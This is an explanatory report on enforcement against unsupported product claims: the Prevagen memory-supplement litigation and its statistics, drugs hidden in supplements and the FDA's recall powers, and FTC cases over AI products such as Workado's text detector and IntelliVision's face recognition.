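Prevagen's active ingredient is apoaequorin, a protein first found in a jellyfish. Quincy advertised Prevagen on national television, with charts in which users' memory improved quickly and dramatically. Mintz's *Cognitive Dissonance* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, lists eight disputed statements, made up of four claims in two versions each. Quincy said that Prevagen improves memory, does so within 90 days, reduces memory problems associated with aging, and brings other benefits such as clearer thinking. It stated each claim once as plain fact and once as "clinically shown". The second version obliged Quincy to have clinical tests with that result.

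NutraIngredients' *Prevagen ordered to remove all memory-improvement claims* (2024) puts the product's sales at $165 million, the complaint's figure for 2007 through mid-2015.

Quincy had several warnings before the lawsuit. *Prevagen*, a timeline by the watchdog group Truth in Advertising (TINA.org), starts with a letter from the FDA in October 2012. Some of Quincy's marketing mentioned Alzheimer's disease at the time, and a supplement sold to treat a disease is an unapproved drug. Memory claims were safer for the company because the FDA regards mild memory loss from aging as normal, so a supplement label may mention it without approval.

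Truth in Advertising wrote to Quincy in September 2015, got no answer, and complained to the FTC nine days later. It also asked five television networks to stop running the advertisements, and asked the Better Business Bureau, a private organization that grades companies, to reconsider Quincy's A+ grade. The bureau withdrew the grade the day after the government sued and restored it in October 2017, after a judge dismissed the case, so the grade did not show whether the pills worked.

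### The Madison Memory Study

Frankfurt Kurnit's *Brain Claims Enjoined* notes that Quincy relied mainly on one placebo-controlled trial. The trial, the company's own Madison Memory Study, enrolled 218 adults aged 40 to 91 with memory concerns. Each took 10 milligrams of apoaequorin or a placebo every day for 90 days. At intervals they completed nine computer tasks that tested skills such as learning a list of words and remembering a route through a maze.

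The basic design was sound because it included a placebo group. People tend to do better on a memory test when they take it again, with or without a supplement, and a placebo group shows how much of the improvement comes from practice.

Across all participants, Prevagen did not beat the placebo by a statistically significant margin on any of the nine tasks. According to the complaint, the researchers then ran more than 30 further analyses of how smaller groups had done on each task. A few of these favored Prevagen. Quincy relied most on the results for people who had scored 0 to 1, or 0 to 2, on the AD8, an eight-question screening test for dementia. Such people have normal memory or only slight impairment.

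Harvard Health's *Court ruling curbs unfounded claims for memory supplement* notes that the published version of the study reported improvement only in a subset of participants, and that nobody knows how much difference the improvement would make in daily life. The study's authors recommended more research. The complaint also alleged that the stomach breaks down apoaequorin like any other protein in food, and that Quincy had no studies showing that the protein reaches the human brain.

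### How thirty tests can make a useless pill look good

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if a difference that large would turn up no more than 5% of the time when the treatment does nothing. A single test of a useless pill therefore has a 95% chance of correctly finding no effect. If somebody runs 30 independent tests, the chance that all of them find no effect is 0.95 multiplied by itself 30 times, which is about 21%. The chance of at least one false positive is

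1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79, or 79%.

A useless pill would produce an average of 1.5 "significant" results in 30 tests, and would have about a 45% chance of producing two or more.

These figures illustrate the problem but aren't exact for the Madison study. Quincy's tests were not independent, since everyone in the 0-to-1 group was also in the 0-to-2 group, and a person who does well on one memory task will probably do well on another. Such overlap usually lowers the chance of at least one false positive. Half of all false positives would favor the placebo, so if only results that favor the pill count, the chance of at least one in 30 independent tests falls to about 53%. That is still far too high to support the words "clinically shown".

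A common correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 30 tests, each result must then meet a threshold of about 0.17%, and the chance of any false positive drops to just under 5%. However, researchers may then miss a real but modest effect. It is better to choose one group and one main task before seeing any data.

Quincy had a sensible reason for choosing its subgroups. A company can't legally sell a supplement as a treatment for dementia, so the intended customers are people without serious impairment. But their results came from a large set of comparisons in a trial that had failed overall. A second trial on just those people, with the main task chosen in advance, would have been a fair test. A Harvard Health writer looked for further high-quality, independent studies of Prevagen and found none, although the lawsuit lasted many times longer than a 90-day trial.

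An AI developer that runs thirty bias tests and advertises the best result is making the same mistake. For many safety claims, however, developers are tempted to test too little. Quincy wanted to find an effect, and each extra test gave it another chance. A developer that hopes to find no dangerous behavior is most likely to find none if it runs only a few small tests, because they would probably miss a rare failure.

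### A judge asks for proof that the claims are wrong

The case nearly ended in its first year, when Judge Louis Stanton of the federal district court in Manhattan dismissed it in September 2017. According to CSPI, a consumer group that later filed a brief supporting the government, he reasoned that the FTC and New York had shown that the later analyses raised the risk of error, but not that Quincy's claims were wrong.

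This reasoning put the burden of proof on the wrong side, since the FTC's policy treats an unsupported claim as deceptive even if it is true. If regulators had to prove that a pill does nothing, they would often need to run their own trial first. The FDA was in much the same position with ephedra, where the lack of evidence favored the seller.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2019) revived the case that February, finding it plausible that Quincy's advertising contradicted the results of its own trial. The supplement industry had hoped the court would criticize the FTC's standard for health claims, but Citeline's *FTC's Prevagen Complaint Revived* reports that it did not.

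### How much evidence is enough

The FTC's standard comes from a 1972 decision about Un-Burn, a Pfizer sunburn lotion advertised as anesthetizing nerves in sunburned skin. The commission dismissed the complaint against Pfizer but decided that a company may not make a claim like this without a reasonable basis. Lawyers still use the name "Pfizer factors" for the considerations that determine how much evidence a claim needs.

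Most of the factors count against Quincy. It sold a health product with a specific promise, which customers could not easily check because memory varies from day to day. Specialists would expect a placebo-controlled trial, and Quincy could evidently afford one, since it had already run one. The factor most favorable to the company is the benefit of a true claim, because a pill that improved memory would help millions of people. If the claim was false, buyers mostly lost money, although some might have put off seeing a doctor about the first signs of dementia.

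In its orders, the FTC generally defines "competent and reliable scientific evidence", its standard for health claims, as research that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The definition doesn't mention randomized trials, and the government has lost at least one case because of this. In September 2014 it asked a federal court in New Jersey to hold Bayer in contempt of an earlier order, because the company was advertising a probiotic supplement without the kind of trial the government's expert wanted. The judge refused in 2015 because the government hadn't told Bayer, in either the order or the FTC's published guidance, that it needed one.

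The FTC's 2022 guidance on health products is more demanding. It replaced a 1998 guide for supplement advertisers and covers everything sold with a health claim, including apps. FTC staff expect randomized trials, and they now also look for a difference between the groups that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter to users. They set no minimum number of trials but give more weight to a finding that independent researchers have repeated. They are also wary of positive results that researchers extract from a trial after it has failed, which the government accused Quincy of relying on.

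The law firm Kelley Drye, a critic of the guidance, has a stake in the argument. Quincy Bioscience's *Page Proof Brief for Defendants-Appellants-Cross-Appellees* (2025) lists the firm as the company's counsel.

### Whether demanding trials violates free speech

Supplement sellers have long argued that the First Amendment limits how much proof the government can demand for their advertising. Trials are expensive, and a company that can't patent an herb may never earn the money back. If regulators ban every claim that lacks a trial, they will suppress some claims that are true. In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted part of this argument. It ruled that before banning a health claim with some scientific support, the FDA had to consider whether a disclaimer would be enough to prevent deception.

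The same court decided the leading case on the FTC's demands, *POM Wonderful v. FTC*, in January 2015. POM sold pomegranate juice and supplements, and its advertisements suggested they could treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. The company had spent more than $35 million on research, so it had far more science to cite than Quincy did. But it used the results selectively. It advertised a 30% reduction in arterial plaque from one small early study, even though a later trial with 289 participants had found no significant difference between juice and placebo after 18 months. As with Prevagen, the researchers in the larger trial found hints of a benefit only when they looked at subgroups afterward.

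The court held that the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so the FTC could punish POM for advertisements it had already run. It also let the FTC require a randomized trial before POM made new claims about disease. POM objected to the expense, and the judges replied that POM could avoid the need for a trial by making a more modest claim and saying plainly how limited the evidence was.

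The court struck down the part of the FTC's order that required at least two trials for every future disease claim. One large, well-run trial might be convincing when other research supports it, and the FTC had not adequately explained why buyers should never hear about such a result.

*POM* is a strong precedent for the FTC, but POM had made claims about serious diseases, and a seller of memory pills can argue that milder claims need less proof. That argument was of limited use to Quincy because the company had run a randomized trial and told the public that the trial supported its claims.

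### The verdict

The case reached a jury in February 2024. The jurors decided only New York's claims and were asked to assess each of the eight statements separately. They found that Quincy lacked competent and reliable scientific evidence for all eight. MedShadow's *Supplements The Regulatory Loopholes Behind Prevagen’s Rise* reports that they also found a tendency to deceive. But they considered only two statements "materially misleading", those saying that Prevagen reduces, or is clinically shown to reduce, memory problems associated with aging.

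It is hard to see why "improves memory" would matter less to a buyer than "reduces memory problems associated with aging". Both are health claims, so the FTC would presume under its own policy that both matter. Stanton nevertheless treated the jury's findings as binding, and in August 2024 he held Quincy liable under the FTC Act for those two statements only.

In November he issued a broader remedy, ordering Quincy to stop using all eight statements and any similar ones, and in December he confirmed that the ban applied nationwide. After that ruling, Quincy complained that the FTC's announcement had left out the jury's findings in the company's favor, according to NutraIngredients.

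### Why Quincy paid no penalty

When the FTC sued in 2017, it wanted to stop the claims and get money back for buyers. It relied on Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court for a "permanent injunction", an order to stop doing something. For decades, courts had interpreted the section as also allowing orders to return money.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that interpretation in April 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. The case concerned a payday lending business that lower courts had ordered to pay about $1.27 billion. The justices held that Section 13(b) allows courts to stop illegal conduct but not to make a company return its earnings. Citeline's *FTC’s Monetary Relief Claims Dismissed In Prevagen Fraud Case* reports that Stanton dismissed the FTC's claim for money from Quincy that September as a result of the ruling.

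The FTC has slower ways to get refunds. It can win a case before its own administrative judge and the commission, then go to court. There it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which is difficult if the seller can point to a published study. It can also seek penalties from companies that violate an FTC rule or an existing order, or that knowingly continue a practice after receiving formal notice that the commission has found it unlawful. In April 2023 it sent notices about unsupported claims to roughly 670 companies.

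*AMG* did not affect New York's claims under state law, so the state asked for penalties and for Quincy's profits. Stanton refused both. In December 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2024) explained that the jury's findings on the other six statements justified "forbearance rather than rigor", and cited evidence that the defendants "intended no harm". The court also considered Quincy harmed by losing all eight statements, because it had spent years building its reputation on them.

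That cost is small next to $165 million in sales. Buyers got nothing from the judgment. TINA.org's *NCPW 2025* notes that some may have paid as much as $90 a month, and that the order did not require Quincy to tell them why the advertisements had changed. In 2020, a court had approved a settlement in a separate class action that offered some customers partial refunds, over TINA.org's objection. Both sides argued that the FTC's silence showed tacit approval of the deal, but the FTC wrote to the court to deny this and repeated that it had seen no adequate evidence for the memory claims.

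### The appeal and the years on sale

Both sides appealed, and three Second Circuit judges heard arguments on February 26, 2026. Mintz's *Cognitive Dissonance II* (2026) describes the hearing. Quincy argued that the jury had acquitted it on six of the eight statements, so banning them was "punishment without liability". The FTC cited the fencing-in doctrine, which lets a court that finds a violation also prohibit closely related conduct. Otherwise a seller could drop the two illegal statements and keep using six that mean nearly the same thing. The judges questioned whether "acquitted" was the right word, since the jury had found all eight statements unsupported.

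New York wants another chance to ask for penalties. It says Stanton denied monetary relief for lack of evidence without letting the state present any. Two of the three appeals judges seemed concerned about how little Stanton had explained that decision, so Quincy may still have to pay. The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026) lists no ruling on the appeal as of June 30, 2026.

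The ban has meanwhile been in force. According to Natural Medicines' *Changes to Prevagen Marketing Claims*, by December 12, 2024, the product's website no longer mentioned memory improvement or clinical proof. The table measures time back from that date.

| Event | Date | Time until the claims came down |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the sales counted in the complaint | 2007 | about 17 years |
| FDA warning letter | October 2012 | 12 years, 2 months |
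| Truth in Advertising's complaint to the FTC | September 2015 | 9 years, 3 months |
| Lawsuit by the FTC and New York | January 2017 | 7 years, 11 months |
| Jury verdict | March 2024 | 9 months |

The FTC can ask a court for a temporary ban while a case is pending, but its docket for the Prevagen case shows no such request. Quincy was therefore free to keep making the claims throughout the lawsuit, including the nine months after a jury found them all unsupported.

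Prevagen is still widely sold, as MedShadow reported in 2026, because the court banned the statements and not the product. After the order, Quincy marketed it as a supplement "for your brain", a phrase so vague that it would be hard to test in a trial.

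## Banned drugs in supplements after warnings and recalls

Researchers who bought recalled supplements that were still on sale found drugs in two-thirds of them. Such cases ought to be easier to deal with than the Prevagen case, which depended on how to interpret a clinical trial. A supplement that contains a prescription drug is illegal whatever its label says, and a laboratory can prove that the drug is there.

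### What the FDA finds, and what it does next

The FDA keeps a public database of supplements in which it has found drugs. Tucker, Fischer and colleagues (2018), in *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements*, counted 776 adulterated products in the entries for 2007 through 2016. All but 14 were for sexual enhancement (353), weight loss (317) or muscle building (92). In 98% of cases, the label did not mention the drug.

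Four in five of the sexual enhancement products contained sildenafil, the active ingredient in Viagra, or a closely related chemical. Sibutramine, which left the US market in 2010 because of heart risks, was in 85% of the weight-loss products. Most of the muscle-building products contained steroids or similar substances. One product in five contained more than one drug, and two products contained six. Six weight-loss products combined sibutramine, which can raise blood pressure, with sildenafil, which lowers it.

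Hidden sildenafil is most dangerous for men who take nitrates, because the combination can make blood pressure fall too far. Doctors tell these men not to take Viagra, so some turn to a "natural" product instead. *FDA Lacks Ability to Effectively Safeguard Public From Risky Supplements* (2019), an article by the research and advocacy group The Pew Charitable Trusts, mentions a 55-year-old man who died in 2017 after seizures caused by erectile dysfunction supplements, some of which contained sildenafil.

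Tucker and colleagues also recorded the most serious warning that followed each discovery. For 360 products (46%), the company announced a voluntary recall. For 342 (44%), the FDA only published a notice telling consumers to avoid the product. For seven, the most serious step was a warning letter to the company, although some companies that recalled a product may also have received one.

The FDA's response also weakened over time. The agency took no action beyond a public notice for 21 of 333 products from 2007 through 2011, and for 321 of 443 over the next five years. One likely reason is that it can't request a recall without knowing which company to ask. It increasingly found products by buying them online or checking international mail, and its warnings named no company for 69% of the later products.

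The FDA caught 28 products a second or third time, at least six months after the previous warning, and 19 of them contained a new drug. Those 28 are only 4% of the products, but that is weak evidence of how many sellers stopped adding drugs, because nobody outside the agency knows how many products it retested. For example, nearly all the muscle-building products entered the database in 2009 and 2010, and the category almost disappeared from it afterwards. This could be because sellers stopped using steroids or because the FDA stopped looking for them.

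### Buying recalled products again

Pieter Cohen of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested supplements that were still on sale after a recall, and published the results in a research letter in *JAMA* in October 2014. Long (2014) describes their method in *Researchers Find Banned Substances in Recalled Weight-Loss, Sports Supplements*. They started with all 274 supplements that companies had recalled between 2009 and 2012 because of drug ingredients. In July and August 2013 they searched manufacturers' and retailers' websites for these products, and kept only those whose name, manufacturer and distributor matched the recall notice. They found 27 and had them analyzed. On average, almost three years had passed since the recall.

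| Type of product | Tested | Still contained a banned drug |
|---|---|---|
| Sports enhancement | 13 | 11 (85%) |
| Weight loss | 9 | 6 (67%) |
| Sexual enhancement | 5 | 1 (20%) |
| All | 27 | 18 (67%) |

Most of the adulterated products contained the same drug that had prompted the recall. Sports products were adulterated most often, which suggests that the drop in entries in the FDA's database after 2010 had more to do with where the agency was looking than with any clean-up. "I was so disheartened," Cohen said of the manufacturers' "chutzpah" in GBH's *Banned drugs still turning up in weight loss supplements* (2014).

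The Council for Responsible Nutrition (CRN), a trade group, read the same numbers as a success. *CRN Decries JAMA for Exaggerating Extent of Findings in New Study* (2014) divides the 18 adulterated products by all 274 recalled ones, gets just under 7%, and concludes that recalls worked more than 93% of the time. CRN has a point that a headline of "two-thirds" leaves out the products that disappeared. But its calculation counts every product the researchers couldn't find as a success, which would include the same pills sold under a new name or products sold only through small shops. The 7% is therefore better read as a minimum. The two-thirds figure is more relevant to a shopper who sees a recalled product back on sale.

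The researchers also could not tell whether the companies had made the adulterated pills after the recall or were selling old stock, though a recall is supposed to remove old stock too. Their tests might have missed new variants of the drugs, which would make the true share higher.

Warning letters have also failed to keep banned drugs out of some supplements. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Tainted Dietary Supplements Put Consumers at Risk* (2018) describes a study that found at least one of four prohibited stimulants in several brands sold after the FDA had written to the manufacturers and issued public notices about the ingredients.

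More recent tests show that the problem persists. *Presence and Quantity of Botanical Ingredients With Purported Performance-Enhancing Properties* (2023) examined sports supplements that listed one of five plant ingredients. Only 11% of the products had accurate labels, and 12% contained a substance the FDA prohibits. The researchers found five prohibited substances, including a drug available in Russia and a stimulant that no country has ever approved. They tested a small number of products, one sample per brand, from a part of the market with a bad reputation, so the 12% figure does not apply to supplements in general.

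*Label Accuracy and Quality of Select Weight-Loss Dietary Supplements* (2024) covers 44 products bought on or near US military bases. Eight had accurate labels, but one of those eight contained DMHA, a stimulant that the Department of Defense prohibits. Many of the other products lacked ingredients listed on their labels, which cheats the buyer but is less dangerous than a hidden drug.

### From warning letters to prosecution

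Unlike a public notice, a warning letter presses the seller to act by identifying the rules it has broken and warning that the FDA may take further action, but the letter doesn't stop sales. Citeline's *Dietary Supplement Sector Warnings Jump With FDA 'Program Alignment'* counts 81 letters to supplement firms in roughly 2017, an increase of more than 30. The FDA had just begun sending inspectors who specialized in supplement rules, so better inspections, rather than worse factories, may explain the increase.

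Some sellers ignore even public warnings. In January 2019 the FDA warned consumers that GoLean Detox, a weight-loss product, contained sibutramine and phenolphthalein, a laxative linked to cancer. According to the 2019 Pew article, the company kept advertising it as "100% natural and organic", and its website recommended it to nursing mothers.

In a voluntary recall, a company takes back its own product, often at the FDA's request, which it can refuse. Citeline's *Despite FDA Request, Consumer Alert, Firm Won't Recall Spiked Supplement* reports that Wave Miami did not act on a request to recall a supplement containing an erectile dysfunction drug, despite a consumer alert in July 2019 and a later warning letter.

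Since 2011 the FDA has also been able to order recalls of food, which legally includes supplements. The FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* for fiscal 2024 describes the procedure. The agency must find a "reasonable probability" that the product is adulterated, or that its label omits a major allergen, and that it will cause serious harm or death. It must then give the company a chance to recall the product voluntarily. If the company doesn't, the FDA can order it to stop distribution immediately, and must offer it a hearing within two days. The agency can order a recall only after these steps.

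The threat can work quickly. FDA's *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* (2015) records that the agency sent USPlabs a formal letter about OxyElite Pro on November 6, 2013, and that the company recalled the product three days later. By then, however, the agency had reviewed the medical records of 46 patients, and it had no such records for most of the products in its database.

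The agency issued its first recall order in April 2018. According to FDA's *Fiscal Year 2018 Annual Report to Congress*, Triangle Pharmanaturals had declined to recall products made with kratom, a plant with stimulant and narcotic-like effects, after tests found *Salmonella* in them. Food Safety News' *Food recalls are a changing mix without being mandatory* (2021) reports three uses of the recall power across all foods in its first eight years. The agency did not use the power in fiscal 2024.

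The recall power also has a gap. In 2019 the FDA's policy was to treat a supplement containing a hidden drug as a drug, and the agency can't order recalls of most drugs. It could therefore order a recall of capsules contaminated with bacteria, but could only request one for capsules spiked with sildenafil. CRN maintains that the FDA already has "ample authority" over such products under drug law. That authority includes seizures and prosecutions, but those require going to court. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Stronger Federal Oversight of Dietary Supplements Will Protect Consumers From Unsafe Products* says that Pew asked Congress to close the gap, and that a 2022 supplement bill, which failed, left the change out.

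In a seizure, US Marshals take the goods at the FDA's request. Nutritional Outlook reports that a seizure in early 2016 removed nearly 90,000 bottles of kratom supplements. Stopping products at the border is easier because the FDA's *Import Alert 54-16* lets staff detain products from listed firms without examining them first. This helps only if staff can recognize the shipment, and an FDA spokeswoman told Long that sellers often declare their pills as unrelated goods.

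Prosecution is the strongest tool. In November 2015, after a year-long sweep, the FDA and other agencies announced civil and criminal actions against 117 makers and distributors of supplements and tainted products. Nutritional Outlook gives no separate count of criminal cases. For only one of the 776 products that Tucker and colleagues studied was the strongest warning a Justice Department announcement. The database tracks warnings, so it probably misses some prosecutions, but it gives a seller little reason to expect one. Cohen told Reuters Health that manufacturers faced "no consequences".

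### How much the FDA can inspect

According to Science News' *Hundreds of dietary supplements are tainted with potentially harmful drugs*, the FDA says it cannot test every supplement on sale. It relies heavily on factory inspections instead. *FDA Finds Problems at 49% of Supplement Manufacturing Sites* (2026), a press release from the testing company ConsumerLab.com, reports that the agency inspected 800 supplement facilities in fiscal 2025 and cited 49.1% of them for failing to follow good manufacturing practice. In 2020 the FDA said the most common failures included having no specification for the identity, purity or strength of the finished product.

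Such citations are an inspector's observations, not a final ruling, and some concern paperwork. The rate at American sites has fallen from 61.5% in fiscal 2015 to 47.6% in 2025, though the FDA inspected different facilities each time. Still, a company that never defined what its capsules should contain can't check whether they contain it.

Congress gave the FDA's supplement office about $7 million more over the fiscal 2020 to 2022 budgets, by Pew's count. The agency as a whole has shrunk since then. FoodNavigator-USA's *Trump purge at FDA and USDA triggers food safety ‘brain drain’* (2026) reports that the FDA lost 3,859 employees in 2025 and another 473 early in 2026, leaving 16,602. These figures cover the whole agency, so they don't show how many supplement inspectors left.

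The FDA can do only a limited number of inspections, as the head of its supplement office acknowledged in NutraIngredients-USA's *Is FDA exploring how to leverage third-party audit information for cGMP compliance?* (2025). Most are routine, and far fewer follow up on a bad test result or a report of harm. The Inspector General's *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2025) found that the FDA was missing its deadlines for food facilities, which it must inspect every three or five years depending on the risk. Inspectors had also tried to visit thousands of facilities that were not operating.

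Nobody has published a reliable figure for how far behind the FDA is on supplements. In November 2025 the HHS Office of Inspector General announced an audit that will begin by counting how many supplement facilities are registered, how many are due for inspection and how many have been inspected. The office expects to finish *Audit of the Food and Drug Administration's Oversight of Dietary Supplements* (2025) in fiscal 2027.

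### What a seal on the bottle means

Private organizations do some of the checking that the FDA does not. The best known are the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), which sets quality standards for medicines, and NSF International, which tests and certifies consumer products. Cadwallader (2022) explains in *Which Features of Dietary Supplement Industry, Product Trends, and Regulation* that certifiers check whether a product contains the labeled dose and is free of microbes and toxins such as heavy metals. Some also test for substances that sports bodies ban, and NSF publishes a list of products it has certified for athletes. If a product passes, the manufacturer may print a seal on the bottle.

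A seal covers only what is in the bottle. A memory pill with exactly the labeled 10 milligrams of its ingredient could pass every test and still do nothing for memory. Shoppers may not realize this, and people could similarly misunderstand audits of AI developers that check a company's procedures but not how its chatbot behaves.

Manufacturers hire the certifiers, which gives them a reason to please manufacturers. But certifiers also have a reputation to protect, since a seal that appears on bad products soon becomes worthless. For its product reviews, ConsumerLab instead chooses products partly by surveying its readers, and shows detailed results to paying members. About one in five supplements it reviews fail on quality, even though it concentrates on popular and established brands.

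There is little good evidence on whether certification seals make products safer. Companies apply voluntarily, and one that spikes its pills with drugs is unlikely to apply for a test that would detect them. So products with seals would probably test cleaner even if certification changed nothing. A fairer study would follow the same brands before and after certification, buying the bottles anonymously from shops and sending them to a laboratory independent of the certifier.

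The number of samples matters as well. Suppose one batch in ten contains a hidden drug. Testing one random batch has a 10% chance of finding it, and it takes 29 random batches to reach a 95% chance. If the manufacturer chooses which bottles to send, testing 29 batches may still miss the drug.

Retailers, unlike certifiers, can refuse to sell anything that has not passed a test. Amazon requires outside testing of the supplements on its site, at the seller's expense, which reaches companies that would never volunteer for it. The requirement doesn't catch everything. Miller (2026), in *Two sexual enhancement supplements sold at Walmart and Amazon recalled*, reports that laboratory tests found undeclared ingredients in products called X10 and biQ-FEL that September. FDA's *A&P Creations LLC Issues Nationwide Recall of X10 Natural Enhancement Supplement* (2026) identifies the drugs in X10 as sildenafil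 and tadalafil, the ingredients of Viagra and Cialis. These two recalls don't show how many other spiked products the retailers kept out, and neither retailer publishes its rejections.

### Are the sellers outlaws?

The supplement industry usually responds that it has nothing to do with these products. Michael McGuffin of the American Herbal Products Association told Long in 2014 that "these are cases of criminals breaking existing law" and that new laws would not make the activity any more illegal. Daniel Fabricant, who had run the FDA's supplement division before moving to a trade group, called the products "drugs masquerading as supplements".

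Much of the evidence supports them. Nearly all the products in the FDA's database belong to three categories, and ordinary vitamins hardly appear. The FDA's spokeswoman described sellers who work from private homes and are hard to find. From 2014 through 2016, at least a third of the adulterated products were found in international mail. But the FDA was searching the mail and the internet, so it was bound to find sellers who use them. Its database can't show how common hidden drugs are in ordinary shops.

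Cohen's results fit the outlaw theory less well. American companies made 20 of the 27 products, and 13 of those (65%) still contained drugs, as did five of the seven foreign products (71%). The companies were selling under the same names that had appeared in the recall notices, so the FDA already knew who they were.

Recent recalls also involve companies with a public name and address, such as A&P Creations in Clermont, Florida. In October 2026 a Minnesota company recalled every lot of its capsules because they contained three undeclared drugs, according to FDA's *Tonight We Ride, LLC Issues Voluntary Recall of Ultimate Forza Male Supplement* (2026). FDA's *Green Lumber Holdings, LLC Issues Recall and Consumer Safety Alert* (2026) reports that a California company followed in November, recalling one lot of "Natural Fuel For Men" that contained tadalafil. Such a company may have spiked its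 own pills or bought them from a supplier who did. If the supplier spiked them, the company failed to test what it sold, which is more a quality control problem than a crime.

The theory also doesn't account for mislabeled products from established brands, such as the one in five that fail ConsumerLab's tests. McGuffin's remark about new laws doesn't address what critics want from them. Spiking a supplement is already illegal, but the power to order recalls would make it easier to get spiked products off the shelves. A mandatory list of products on sale, which CRN itself supports, would also help.

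## Federal and Texas cases over measurable claims for AI products

Between September 2024 and August 2025, regulators settled with five companies whose claims about their AI products were specific enough to test. The FTC brought four of the cases, against the sellers of a detector of AI-written text, a face recognition system, a weapons scanner and a "robot lawyer". Texas brought the fifth, against a company whose software summarizes hospital records. None of the companies admitted the allegations, and no court tested the evidence.

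### Workado's 98% accuracy

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale, sold a tool for detecting whether a person or a chatbot had written a text. On its website, the company advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said it had trained the detector on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia. Unlimited use cost $49 a month. Workado aimed the tool mainly at marketers and students, who might worry that a search engine or a professor would penalize them for AI-written text.

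According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Workado, the company had neither built the detector nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. It used a free model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis. The students had trained the model only on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% figure came from their tests on academic text. When they tested it on other writing, its accuracy was 74.5% at best, and it recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written text. They posted all these results online, including those that contradicted Workado's claim.

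The FTC shortened this to an accuracy rate of "just 53 percent" when it announced the case. That number is only the share of AI-written text that the detector caught. It is the right number for a marketer who wants to know whether a chatbot's draft will pass as human, and the FTC could fairly compare the detector to a coin toss for that purpose. But a professor deciding whether to accuse a student needs to know how often the detector flags human writing as AI-generated, which the number doesn't measure.

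### How accuracy depends on the test

In a test where half the texts are human, accuracy is the average of the share of AI texts the detector catches and the share of human texts it clears. If the FTC's figures of 74.5% accuracy and 53.2% of AI texts caught both come from one such test, the detector cleared about 95.8% of the human texts. The table applies the same two rates, 53.2% and 95.8%, to other mixtures of AI and human texts.

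| AI-written share of the texts | Accuracy | Share of flagged texts that a person wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.5% | 42% |
| 50% | 74.5% | 7% |
| 90% | 57.5% | 1% |

Workado could therefore have advertised an accuracy above 90% even on non-academic text by testing its detector mostly on human writing. A program that labeled every text human-written would score 90% on the mixture in the top row. Yet the detector's positive results are least reliable on that mixture. In a class where one essay in ten came from a chatbot, about four in ten of the students it flagged would have written their own essays.

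The detector's accuracy also depended on the kind of writing. *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, Sivesind and Winje's summary of their student project, reports that the academic detector caught 99.7% of ChatGPT's research abstracts. Its other figures imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. On non-academic text, it probably flagged a similar share of human writing, around 4%, but it missed almost half of the AI writing. It had apparently learned to recognize ChatGPT abstracts and little else. The students had also released versions trained on Wikipedia introductions, which would have been closer to what Workado said it was selling.

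Jabarian and Imas (2025) ran a much better test in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They collected 1,992 human passages from news, blogs, novels, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews, all from before 2020 to ensure that no chatbot had written them. They then had four AI models write a counterpart to each passage, and ran everything through four detectors. They also tested the detectors on passages under 50 words and on text disguised by "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to escape detection.

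The best detector, a commercial product called Pangram, produced almost no false positives or false negatives on medium and long passages. A free detector built on the same base model as Workado's, but trained on the output of a much older AI system, often did little better than guessing. A detector could therefore be 98% accurate on everyday writing, but a seller needs evidence for its own product.

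Jabarian and Imas also point out that a detector scores each text, and somebody has to choose the score at which a text counts as AI-written. A higher cut-off protects human writers but lets more AI text through. They recommend regular public audits, since new models and better humanizers can make old results obsolete.

A fair test of Workado's claim would have used marketing copy and student essays of typical length, along with AI versions from every system named in the advertisement. It would have included some AI text that people had edited and excluded any text the model had been trained on. Workado would have reported the number of texts tested, how often the detector flagged human writing as AI, and how often it missed AI writing, using the same cut-off as the product it sold.

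The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) requires Workado to keep documents on where its test data came from, how it separated test data from training data, and why the data suits the way customers will use the product. The company may not make any claim about a detector's effectiveness without reliable evidence. It also had to email its subscribers about the settlement, but it paid nothing.

The FTC's order against Workado seems to have lost a useful requirement. *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a duty to post a summary of the evidence on Workado's website within a day of making a claim, but the order has no such provision. One of the order's definitions still refers to the provision by title, and the FTC did not mention the requirement when announcing the final order. Workado therefore has to keep its evidence for the government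 but doesn't have to show it to customers.

### IntelliVision's "zero" bias

IntelliVision, a California company, made face recognition software used in products such as home security systems, which owners could unlock with their faces. The FTC's *Complaint* against the company says that from late 2018 to early 2024 its website promised "zero gender or racial bias". IntelliVision also claimed that it had trained the software on millions of faces and that no photo or video could fool it. It told trade customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market.

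IntelliVision had submitted its software several times since 2019 to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that tests face recognition. NIST's published results showed that the software's error rates differed by sex and region of birth. As of December 2023, none of IntelliVision's algorithms ranked in NIST's top 100 for how rarely they failed to recognize the same person in two pictures. The "millions of faces" were pictures of about 100,000 people plus computer-made variations. The FTC concluded that IntelliVision had no testing to support its claims about bias.

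It is less clear what IntelliVision would have needed to prove. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, supported the case but did not want it to define bias as unequal error rates. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) mentions other possible definitions, such as an intention to discriminate or carelessness in training. But because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, Ferguson thought the company needed evidence for every meaning a reasonable customer might give its claim, including equal error rates.

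This rule gives sellers a good reason to be specific. If a company states how much its false match rates differ between men and women in a named test, it has to support only that statement, and customers can look up the result. The company could still choose the measure that makes its product look best, but outsiders would at least know which measure it chose.

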